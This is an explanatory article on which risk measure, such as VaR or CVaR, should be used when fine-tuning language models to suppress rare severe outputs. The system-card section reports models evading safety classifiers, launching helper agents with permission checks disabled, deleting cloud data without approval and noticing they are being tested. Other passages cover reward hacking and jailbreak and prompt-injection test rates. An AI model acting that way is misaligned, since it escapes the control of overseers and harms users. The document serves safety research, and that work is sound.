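# Which Risk Measure a Language Model Should Be Trained Against to Prevent Rare Harmful Outputs

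## Why average harm can hide rare severe outputs

A risk measure is a rule that turns a distribution of possible losses or harms into one number. Banks and insurers use risk measures to judge their exposure to large losses, because the average loss is a poor guide to the losses that could ruin them. Researchers have also begun to use risk measures when fine-tuning language models, to make very harmful outputs rarer. Most fine-tuning methods optimize an average, and a severe output that occurs once in ten thousand responses may barely change that average.

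### Policies, reward models and RLHF

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software samples one. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward, a rule π that assigns these probabilities is called a policy.

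Developers commonly adjust the policy by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) breaks into three steps. First, developers train the model on examples of good responses to produce a fixed reference policy, π₀. Next, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, r(x, y), that gives higher scores to responses people prefer. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of one response winning depends only on the gap between the two scores. For instance, a response that scores 2 points higher would win about 88% of comparisons.

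In the last step, developers adjust the policy to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over prompts from a training set and responses sampled from the policy. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty helps to keep the text fluent, and it discourages the policy from drifting towards odd responses that the reward model happens to overrate.

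The KL penalty gives little protection against rare outputs, though, because it is also an average. Suppose the reference policy gives some dangerous kind of response in 0.01% of cases. If fine-tuning raises that share to 1% and keeps all other responses in the same proportions to one another, the divergence is only about 0.036. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.0036 points of reward, which a trivial gain in helpfulness would offset. Removing the dangerous responses altogether would produce an even smaller divergence, about 0.0001. The KL penalty therefore does little to discourage either change, and the outcome depends on how much weight the rest of the objective gives to the dangerous responses.

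### Safe RLHF and the cap on expected cost

A single reward score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated the two. Their annotators ranked each pair of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also labeled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The researchers used the harmlessness rankings and safety labels to train a cost model, c(x, y), which gives a response y to a prompt x a higher score the more harmful it is. The labels set the zero point, because training pushes the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

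The goal they first wrote down was strict. The policy should earn as much reward as possible while every response to every prompt costs no more than zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that for all possible responses, so they replaced it with a condition on the average:

maximize E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

Here d is an adjustable margin. Training enforces the cap by weighting the cost with a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the average cost is above the cap and falls once the policy meets it.

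The method worked well against common harms. After three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model, the share of responses that human annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the researchers' evaluation prompts. The adaptive weight also balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of the seven fixed weights they tried. But this was an easy test of training against average harm, because the model started out giving harmful responses about half the time and these common failures dominated the average.

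A policy can stay under a cap on expected harm while still producing a few severely harmful responses because, as Chaudhary and colleagues point out, the scores of good responses offset those of bad ones. In Safe RLHF, safe responses have negative scores, so if 9,999 responses score −1 and one scores 1000, the average is about −0.9, which is under a cap of zero. The policy could lower the average further by rewording harmless responses so that they score −2, while leaving the harmful one unchanged.

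A learned cost model would probably never output 1000. Its training loss flattens out once a harmful response scores well above zero, so training does little to raise a catastrophic response's score far above that of a merely bad one. This makes the offsetting easier. The multiplier also falls once the average is low enough, which weakens the pressure on the remaining harmful responses. Dai and colleagues observed this in their third round, when the model was already safe enough by their criterion and training tended to hold harmlessness steady. They count it as a benefit because it avoids needless refusals, and for ordinary harms it may well be one.

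A cap on expected cost remains a standard starting point. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) uses one, with costs bounded symmetrically around zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF with the same formula. One successor it lists, HC-RLHF, requires high statistical confidence that the policy meets the cap, but the cap still applies to expected cost. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object that such a cap guarantees nothing about the worst outcomes. Their examples of rare but severe harm include toxic replies and leaks of private data.

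### Three policies with the same average

The following example assumes an ideal cost scale with no negative costs, where a cost of 1000 is a hundred times as bad as a cost of 10.

- Policy A has a cost of 10 in 1% of its responses and 0 in the rest.
- Policy B has a cost of 1000 in 0.01% of its responses and 0 in the rest.
- Policy C has a cost of 0.1 in every response.

Policy A might be a coding assistant that, once in a hundred tasks, overwrites a file, and the user loses an afternoon's work. Policy B might be an assistant that almost always behaves well but, once in ten thousand conversations, gives a person in crisis detailed instructions for suicide. Policy C might be a chatbot that slightly overstates its confidence in every answer.

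Each policy produces a total cost of 1000 over 10,000 responses, so each has a mean cost of 0.1. Any cap on expected cost therefore allows all three policies or none, and any multiplier on expected cost penalizes them equally. If policy B earns slightly more reward than the others, fine-tuning will favor it. Someone who trusts the cost scale completely and cares only about total harm can accept that result, but most people would want to know which of the three policies they were deploying.

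### Quantiles, tails and value at risk

To tell the policies apart, we need each one's distribution of costs. We build it by repeatedly drawing a prompt, sampling a response from the policy, and recording the response's cost. The quantile at level q is the smallest cost such that at least a fraction q of the responses have that cost or less. The median is the quantile at level 0.5. The tail is the high-cost end of the distribution.

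Here, outcomes are costs, so higher is worse, and alpha is the fraction of worst outcomes, so alpha = 1% refers to the worst hundredth. Value at risk (VaR) at level alpha is the smallest cost that at most a fraction alpha of responses exceed, or the quantile at level 1 − alpha. Conventions differ between authors. Banks often write VaR at alpha = 1% as "99% VaR". Chaudhary and colleagues use rewards, where lower is worse, and reversing the sign turns their rewards into costs.

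| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of responses with any cost | 1% | 0.01% | 100% |
| VaR at alpha = 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| VaR at alpha = 0.5% | 10 | 0 | 0.1 |
| VaR at alpha = 0.005% | 10 | 1000 | 0.1 |

VaR at 1% is 0 for both A and B, because no more than 1% of their responses cause any harm. Policy C is therefore the worst of the three by this measure, although its responses are never worse than a nuisance. The worst policy is A at 0.5% and B at 0.005%. The ranking depends heavily on how alpha compares with the frequency of the harm, which a developer may not know in advance.

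VaR also doesn't measure how severe the harm is beyond the threshold. If the harm from policy B's rare response were a million instead of a thousand, the policy's VaR at 1% would still be 0. Its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average harm over the worst fraction alpha of cases, would increase.

### How developers report harmful outputs

Developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. In two cards from September 2026, most of the headline figures for harmful responses are averages, but the cards also include some tail figures.

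Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a harmless response rate, the share of harmful prompts to which the model responds without facilitating the harm. Across 16 policy areas and seven languages, the rate was 94.67% for the model on its own and 99.53% with the system prompt of the company's consumer app. This kind of rate averages scores that can only be 0 or 1, so it doesn't measure severity. Graders marked as a failure one response that declined to name an injection dose but then explained how to inject more safely. That response lowers the rate as much as one that helped someone plan a violent attack would. On this kind of measure, policy A would score 99% and policy B 99.99%, so policy B would look safer even though it can produce the far worse output.

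Anthropic also reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions from internal use, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with the permission checks disabled. That is roughly the frequency of the bad outcome in policy B, and behavior this rare would hardly change an average over ordinary use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise reports safety mainly as a pass rate, the share of difficult prompts on which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. The prompts come from cases that earlier models handled badly, so the rate does not estimate how often harm occurs in normal use.

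Other figures in the same card are more sensitive to rare failures because they count repeated attempts. In one set of jailbreak tests, where an attacker tries to get the model to ignore its safety training, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. In an outside test of prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, the estimated success rate of attacks over 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. With 15 independent attempts, policy A would fail at least once about 14% of the time and policy B about 0.15%. But these tests count every failure equally, however severe, so policy B still looks much safer.

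In a simulation, OpenAI reran 54,218 of its own employees' coding tasks and graded misaligned behavior on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. GPT-6 Astra received level 3 flags in 34 tasks (0.063%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 73 (0.135%), and neither received any at level 4. Flags at levels 1 and 2 were far more common, at 13.62% and 19.46% of tasks.

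If severity level is the quantity being measured, VaR can be read directly from these numbers. At alpha = 0.1%, VaR is 3 for GPT-5.6 Sol and at most 2 for GPT-6 Astra. At alpha = 1%, it is 1 or 2 for both models and no longer shows the difference in severe behavior. The comparison is uncertain because the tool responses were simulated and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, a count by severity contains information about rare harm that a pass rate lacks.

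A developer evaluating a finished model can look at several such figures. Fine-tuning, however, minimizes a single number, and policies A, B and C score the same if that number is the mean. Preventing rare severe outputs therefore requires training against a different number.

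## Which randomness the risk measure is applied to

The cost of a response varies because users send different prompts, the policy samples different responses to the same prompt, and the people whose judgments trained the cost model disagree. An objective that minimizes the CVaR of the cost must specify which of these sources of randomness the worst fraction alpha covers, because different choices can favor different policies.

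### Three tails from the same costs

Let c(X, Y) be the cost when the prompt X comes from a training set and the policy samples the response Y. CVaR can enter the objective in three places:

- The pooled tail, CVaR(c(X, Y)), is the average cost over the worst fraction alpha of all prompt–response pairs.
- The per-prompt tail, E[CVaR(c(X, Y) | X)], takes the worst fraction alpha of the responses to each prompt separately, then averages the results over prompts.
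- The tail of prompt averages, CVaR(E[c(X, Y) | X]), takes the average cost for each prompt, then averages over the worst fraction alpha of prompts.

Suppose that 90% of prompts ask for a recipe, 10% ask for the lethal dose of a medicine, and alpha is 1%. Policy D gives an unsafe cooking temperature in 1% of its recipes and answers every lethal-dose question with a vague hint. Each of these outputs has a loss of 20. Policy E always gives safe recipes. It refuses 80% of lethal-dose questions but answers the other 20% with a precise figure, which has a loss of 100.

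| | Policy D | Policy E | Safer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 2.18 | 2 | E |
| Pooled tail | 20 | 100 | D |
| Per-prompt tail | 20 | 10 | E |
| Tail of prompt averages | 20 | 20 | Tie |

Precise lethal doses make up 2% of policy E's responses, so they fill the entire pooled tail. In the per-prompt tail, policy E scores 100 on the dangerous prompt and 0 on the recipe, which counts nine times as much. The tail of prompt averages is the same for both policies, because a constant hint and an occasional precise answer both average 20.

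*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) uses an equivalent definition of CVaR that helps explain these differences. Converted to costs, this definition says that CVaR is the highest weighted average cost possible when each case has a weight between 0 and 1/alpha and the weights average 1. The pooled tail allows any such weights. The per-prompt tail requires the weights to average 1 within each prompt, so a dangerous prompt never counts for more than its normal share. The tail of prompt averages requires the same weight for every response to a given prompt. The pooled tail has the fewest restrictions, so it is never smaller than the other two.

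The pooled tail looks like the best fit for preventing rare severe outputs, at least if the mix of prompts is right. Its weakness is that fixing one failure doesn't change it if others at least as bad still fill the tail. For example, Policy D could stop giving unsafe cooking temperatures and its pooled tail would still be 20.

### What published methods compute

Chaudhary and colleagues train on the pooled tail. In each round, their algorithm samples 128 prompts and generates one response to each. It eventually keeps only the responses with the lowest rewards. In one of their toxicity tasks, alpha is 20%, so it keeps 26 responses. About 30% of the training prompts in that task are toxic, or roughly 38 of the 128, so all 26 could easily come from toxic prompts.

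*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the per-prompt tail. The method samples several responses to each prompt, and a small network predicts a separate tail threshold for each prompt. Liu and colleagues attribute the same per-prompt formula to Chaudhary and colleagues, but Chaudhary and colleagues' algorithm ranks single responses to different prompts against each other, which estimates the pooled tail. An alpha of 20% therefore means different things in the two papers. For Liu and colleagues, it covers the worst fifth of responses to every prompt, including harmless prompts.

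Some safety evaluations use prompt averages instead. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled response shows some unwanted behavior, and then study the highest of these probabilities. If the cost is 1 when the behavior occurs and 0 otherwise, a prompt's elicitation probability is its average cost, so the upper quantiles of this probability across prompts are VaRs of the prompt averages.

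Jones and colleagues also define an aggregate risk, the chance that at least one response shows the behavior when the model answers each of n prompts once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that prompt i elicits a harmful output. If 100,000 prompts each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful output is about 63%. A model can therefore have low average harm on even its worst prompts and still fail somewhere in a large deployment.

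### Prompts in training and prompts in use

All three objectives depend on how often each kind of prompt appears in the training set, and researchers usually choose that mix for convenience. For example, Chaudhary and colleagues trained on 30% toxic prompts and tested on 50%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often real users write toxic prompts.

The mix of prompts can determine which policy looks safer. If questions about lethal doses make up 0.1% of prompts instead of 10%, policy E's precise answers are 0.02% of its responses, and its pooled tail at alpha = 1% falls from 100 to 2. Policy D's stays at 20 because its unsafe recipes now fill most of the tail. Policy E now looks safer by the pooled tail, although neither policy has changed its behavior on any prompt.

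People who want harmful output also change the mix of prompts. They can repeat a prompt until it works. Ten attempts at the lethal-dose question would get at least one precise answer from policy E about 89% of the time, and would never get one from policy D. They can also share the prompts that succeed and write new ones that no training set contains.

The tail of prompt averages offers some protection against this. By the weighting definition above, it equals the highest average cost under any mix of prompts in which no prompt's share grows by more than a factor of 1/alpha. At alpha = 1%, that covers up to a hundredfold increase in the share of dangerous prompts. But reweighting can't add prompts that are missing from the training set, so the guarantee doesn't cover new jailbreaks.

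Jones and colleagues say testing misses failures both because deployment prompts differ in kind from test prompts and because there are far more of them. Their forecasts address the difference in number and assume both sets of prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest that prompts from a beta test could partly correct for the difference in kind, but not for changes over time.

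*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly forecasts the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a probability of harm above some threshold. If 0.1% of prompts exceed the threshold, the chance is about 63% for 1,000 prompts. The test used 309 prompts with 25 paraphrases of each, split into an evaluation set and a simulated deployment set. Both sets came from the same collection, so the test covered extrapolation to more prompts but not to unfamiliar attacks.

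A developer could reduce the problem by keeping ordinary and adversarial prompts in separate sets and computing a tail for each, so that the ratio between them no longer determines which failures enter the tail. The adversarial set would still need regular additions, since attackers adapt to what the latest model refuses.

### Hidden disagreement among annotators

So far, each prompt-response pair has had a single cost. In practice, a scorer learns from many people who judge by different standards. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the scorer's input, such as who the annotator was or whether they were told to judge helpfulness or harmlessness.

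"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that standard preference learning ranks each response by its average chance of beating the alternatives, a voting rule known as Borda count. A mild preference among many people can therefore outweigh a serious harm to a few. In the paper's example, a chatbot for college applicants learns to stop mentioning Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, because most of its users come from richer families and prefer other content.

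Their alternative is to learn a distribution of scores for each response and judge the response by a low quantile. They use the 0.01-quantile, so a response needs a good score even under nearly the least favorable hidden context. If the scores are negated so that higher is worse, this is VaR at alpha = 1%. The prompt and response are fixed, so all the randomness comes from the hidden context.

To test the idea, they fine-tuned the open language model Llama-2-7B as a scorer on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. At first the scorers could distinguish the two standards from the prompt alone, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels 63% of the time when both used the same standard.

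The researchers then collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, each with one safe response and one harmful one, and counted how often each scorer preferred the harmful response. They also measured how often each scorer agreed with people about which response to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

| Scorer | Preferred the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
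| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 0.01-quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten score levels, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten score levels, 0.01-quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

With ten score levels, switching from the mean to the 0.01-quantile cut harmful preferences from 60 to 25 of the 187 pairs and left helpfulness accuracy unchanged. However, the experiment tested only the scorers and did not include training a policy against them. The relabeling also made the conflict between standards unusually strong.

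In the version with a normal distribution, the quantile is just the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations, so it amounts to a penalty for disagreement. Comparisons record which response won but not by how much, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that they can't always be used to determine even the average score. An estimate of the worst hundredth therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. The method also doesn't measure uncertainty from a shortage of data. If every annotator misjudged a new kind of harm in the same way, the learned distribution would be narrow even though it was wrong.

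### Errors in the scorer

A shortage of data particularly affects tail objectives because severe harms are rare in preference data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that a scorer can be accurate on average while optimization concentrates on the responses where the scorer's error is largest. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that strong optimization pushes a policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the scorer's training data.

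Suppose a policy gives a severely harmful response once in 10,000 times, and the cost model mistakenly gives its top score to one harmless response in 1,000. About ten of every eleven top-scoring responses are false alarms. CVaR at alpha = 0.1% would mostly average over these false alarms, and training would teach the policy to avoid harmless answers, such as sensible advice about medicine doses. A severe response that the cost model scores as safe would not enter the tail.

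Ni and Lai analyze how much damage wrong labels can do. In their setting, an adversary flips up to C preference labels over K rounds of training. They bound the regret, the total shortfall compared with the best policy, by a quantity that grows as

√(K/alpha) + C/alpha

leaving out factors that don't depend on alpha, K or C. Going from the plain average (alpha = 100%) to alpha = 1% multiplies the ordinary statistical term by 10 and the term for flipped labels by 100. The bound applies to one algorithm with a simple linear reward, so the figures don't carry over directly to language models. The reason for the difference does: CVaR can give a single bad case up to 1/alpha times its normal weight, along with any error in its score.

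Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the result also depends on the shape of the errors. They write a score as the sum of a true value and an error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then cases above a very high score threshold are there because of their errors, and their true value is ordinary on average. They state this for rewards, but the mathematics also holds for costs. With such a cost model, making alpha smaller would eventually fill the tail with responses no more harmful than usual. If the errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and true harm has no upper limit, a higher threshold does select more harmful responses.

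Their best-known result is that a KL penalty can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed. Some policy always has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as you like, because it gives a tiny probability to responses with enormous, mistaken rewards. A tail objective on the reward prevents this, since a few enormous rewards barely affect the worst fraction alpha. A tail limit on cost alone doesn't prevent it, because the policy is still trained on the average reward.

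It is less clear whether real scorers have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-reward sequence in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 while moving the policy very far from the reference. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't prove it, and the models were small by current standards.

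Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, likewise say that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They therefore created heavy tails by raising reward scores to powers as high as 10 while keeping their signs, then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the altered scores. With a KL penalty, a higher training reward did not reliably bring a higher score from a stronger, separate reward model. The two scores rose together more consistently when the researchers replaced the KL penalty with a higher-order Rényi divergence, which penalizes a model much more heavily for making a rare response common.

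In the earlier example, the share of dangerous responses rises from 0.01% to 1%. The Rényi divergence of order 2, log E[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], is then about 0.68, or 19 times the KL divergence. If training instead removes the dangerous responses, both divergences stay close to zero. A Rényi penalty could therefore help prevent training from making rare harms more common, but it would do little to remove those the reference policy already produces.

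### Cost, reward, or reward with the KL penalty inside

A developer must also choose which score the risk measure applies to. With a separate cost model, the objective could be:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to CVaR(c(x, y)) ≤ d

where d is now the highest tail cost allowed. The tail then contains the responses that the cost model considers most harmful, and extra helpfulness cannot move a response out of it.

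If the risk measure applies to a single reward, the tail contains the answers that the reward model scores lowest. In the experiments of Chaudhary and colleagues, the reward measured positive sentiment or the absence of toxicity, so a low reward identified the kind of text they wanted to prevent. A general reward model also gives low scores to confused, rude or needlessly unhelpful answers, which could crowd harmful ones out of the tail. A harmful answer that is also very helpful might score well enough to fall outside the tail. The standard scorer that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on combined data made this kind of mistake in a quarter of the jailbreak pairs.

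Liu and colleagues go further and put the KL penalty inside the risk measure, which they apply to

G(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

A response can now enter the tail just because the policy has become more likely to give it. With β at 0.1 and a fixed threshold, a response that starts one point above the threshold enters the tail once it is about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference policy. For a response of 100 tokens, this takes only a 10.5% rise in the probability of each token. Similarly, a harmful response that starts one point below the threshold leaves the tail once it is about 1/22,000 as likely as under the reference policy, and the pressure to make it even rarer then stops.

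Chaudhary and colleagues combine the two approaches. They choose the tail by reward alone, then apply the KL penalty only to the responses they keep. Nothing directly penalizes the policy's drift on the responses they discard, which are often answers to ordinary prompts.

A tail limit on a separate cost has the clearest meaning for preventing severe harm when the KL penalty is kept outside the limit and applied to all responses. This requires a second scorer, which Chaudhary and colleagues count as a drawback of Safe RLHF. The scorer also has to be accurate on the most harmful responses, where it has the fewest examples to learn from.

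## The coherence axioms and whether they fit language model outputs

After deciding what to measure, a developer still needs to choose a risk measure. Researchers in finance narrowed the choice by listing properties that a sensible measure should have. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) defines four such properties, or axioms, for losses measured in money, and calls the measures that satisfy them coherent. Scores from a learned cost model have no natural zero or unit, and one user's good answer can't offset another user's harm, so each axiom needs a new justification before it applies to text.

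### Four axioms and three further properties

Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, describe the risk of a financial position as the money its owner must add to make it acceptable to a supervisor. Let Z and W be two random costs, and let ρ(Z) be the risk of Z. The four axioms are:

- Monotonicity: if Z ≤ W in every case, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(W). A position that never costs more is never riskier.
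- Translation invariance: ρ(Z + m) = ρ(Z) + m for any constant m. A certain extra cost of 5 adds 5 to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λZ) = λρ(Z) for any λ ≥ 0. Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + W) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(W). Holding two positions together is no riskier than holding them separately.

Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, report a consensus that any risk measure needs at least the first two. The other two are more controversial. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, replaced them with a weaker condition, convexity:

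ρ(λZ + (1 − λ)W) ≤ λρ(Z) + (1 − λ)ρ(W) for λ between 0 and 1

Every coherent measure is convex, but a convex measure can let risk grow faster than the size of a position.

Two more properties are common in this literature. A measure is law-invariant if any two costs with the same distribution have the same risk. It is comonotonic additive if ρ(Z + W) = ρ(Z) + ρ(W) whenever Z and W rise and fall together, so combining costs that never offset each other does not reduce their total risk.

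Majumdar and Pavone (2017) argue in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that robots should use measures with all of these properties. They imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the damage the robot might do. To make the deposit meaningful, they begin with an extra axiom that costs are measured in money.

The table shows which properties each measure has. The entropic risk of a cost Z is (1/θ) log E[exp(θZ)], where a larger θ means stronger aversion to severe costs. Spectral measures average the quantiles of the cost, with weights that never fall as the cost rises. Distortion measures apply a function g to the tail probabilities before averaging.

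| | Monotone | Translation invariant | Positively homogeneous | Subadditive | Convex | Law-invariant | Comonotonic additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean plus variance | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| VaR | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| CVaR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entropic risk | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
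| Spectral | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distortion, concave g | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distortion, non-concave g | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

VaR is a distortion measure with a non-concave g. Some authors, including Majumdar and Pavone, reserve "distortion" for the coherent ones. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates the two, as the table does.

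### How VaR and mean plus variance fail

Suppose a response can contain a wrong medicine dose, a leaked phone number, or both. Each occurs independently with probability 0.7% and adds 10 to the response's harm score. Each has a VaR of 0 at alpha = 1%, because fewer than 1% of responses contain it. But the chance that a response contains at least one is 1 − 0.993², or about 1.4%, so the VaR of the total harm score is 10. This is greater than the sum of the two separate VaRs, which is 0, so VaR violates subadditivity.

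The problem in this example gets worse with more kinds of harm. If each of Safe RLHF's 14 categories of harm occurred independently in 0.7% of responses, each category's VaR at alpha = 1% would be 0, yet about 9.4% of responses would contain some harm.

It also matters whether the two harms occur together. The next table compares the sum of the separate risks with the risk of the total cost, first when the wrong dose and the leaked number are independent, then when they always appear in the same responses. VaR and CVaR use alpha = 1%, and entropic risk uses θ = 0.1.

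| | Sum of separate risks | Total, independent | Total, always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| VaR | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| CVaR | 14 | 10.05 | 14 |
| Entropic risk | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

When harms are independent, the CVaR of their total is lower than the sum of their separate CVaRs, and when they coincide, the two are equal. Entropic risk equals the sum for independent harms and exceeds it when they coincide, so it is neither subadditive nor comonotonic additive. This isn't necessarily a defect, because a single jailbreak that produces several harms at once may be worse than the same harms scattered over many conversations. A developer who believes this has a reason not to require either property.

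A more basic problem with mean plus variance is that it can rise when some responses become less harmful and none become more harmful. Suppose every response from a policy has a harm score of 10. The variance is 0, so the mean plus the variance is 10. If half of the responses become harmless, with a score of 0, the mean falls to 5 but the variance rises to 25, so the total triples to 30.

Near the original policy, training would therefore push the policy away from harmless responses. Making a response with loss z slightly more common changes the objective as if that response had loss z + (z − 10)², which is 100 for a harmless response and 10 for a harmful one. Using the standard deviation instead of the variance makes the measure positively homogeneous but not monotone. For a policy that is harmful in 80% of responses, the mean plus one standard deviation is 12, compared with 10 for a policy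 that is always harmful.

### Coherent measures as worst-case averages

Apart from a technical continuity condition, a measure is coherent exactly when it has the form

ρ(Z) = max E_Q[Z], over all Q in a fixed set 𝒬

Each Q assigns new probabilities to the same outcomes, and E_Q is the average under those probabilities. In this dual form of the measure, the risk is the worst of these averages over all Q in the set.

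Such a maximum satisfies the axioms. Every average shifts and scales with the costs, and no average falls when every cost rises, so the same is true of their maximum. The maximum is subadditive because Z + W must be averaged under a single Q, while Z and W separately can each have a different worst Q. The converse is harder to prove, and it means that choosing a coherent measure amounts to choosing 𝒬, the changes in probability to guard against.

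For the mean, 𝒬 contains only the original probabilities. For CVaR, it contains the reweightings in Ni and Lai's definition, which make no outcome more than 1/alpha times as likely. In the earlier example, policy A has a cost of 10 in 1% of responses, and policy B has a cost of 1000 in 0.01%. Making these bad outcomes a hundred times as likely gives both policies an average cost of 10. A thousandfold increase would raise policy B's average to 100, but policy A's can't exceed 10, its average when every response is bad. A developer who considers policy B more dangerous therefore has to guard against bad outcomes becoming more than a hundred times as likely.

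At the extreme, 𝒬 contains every possible reweighting, and the risk is the highest cost that can occur. Majumdar and Pavone object to this measure because a car designed never to crash would never leave the garage. The measure is even less useful for language models, because a model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible response a nonzero probability. The highest cost is therefore the same under every policy, and the measure can't distinguish between policies.

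Convex measures have a similar form, except that each Q carries a penalty, which the measure subtracts from the average cost. Föllmer and Weber interpret each Q as a model of the world, with a higher penalty for models that deserve less weight. For entropic risk, as *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018) also shows, the penalty is

(1/θ) · KL(Q ‖ P)

where P is the original distribution. Entropic risk therefore has no fixed limit on how much more likely an outcome can become. Larger shifts simply cost more, and a higher θ makes them cheaper. Unlike the KL penalty in fine-tuning, this penalty limits how pessimistic the risk measure is about the outcomes of a given policy.

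### Comparing policies by their cost distributions

Monotonicity compares costs case by case, but two policies write different responses to the same prompt, so it isn't obvious which responses to pair. Law invariance removes the need to pair them. If every quantile of one policy's costs is at or below the matching quantile of another's, a monotone and law-invariant measure never ranks the first policy as riskier. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance, and Chittepu and colleagues base their training method on it. There seems to be little reason to give up monotonicity if the cost model ranks harms in the right order.

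Law invariance is more debatable. *Inverse Optimization of Convex Risk Functions* (2016) calls it natural when only the distribution of losses is available, as is usual when people estimate risk from samples. But a developer who samples a language model's responses also knows which prompt produced each one. Suppose one policy gives harmful answers to 1% of users in every language, while another gives them to all speakers of a language that makes up 1% of traffic and to no one else. If the harms are equally severe, the cost distributions are identical, so any law-invariant measure of the pooled costs assigns both policies the same risk.

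A law-invariant measure also can't guard against one specific shift, such as a wave of jailbreaks aimed at questions about poisons, without treating every other group of responses of the same size in the same way. A developer worried about a particular shift could instead use the higher of two averages, one over ordinary prompts and one over adversarial prompts. This measure is coherent, with two members in its set 𝒬, but it isn't law-invariant.

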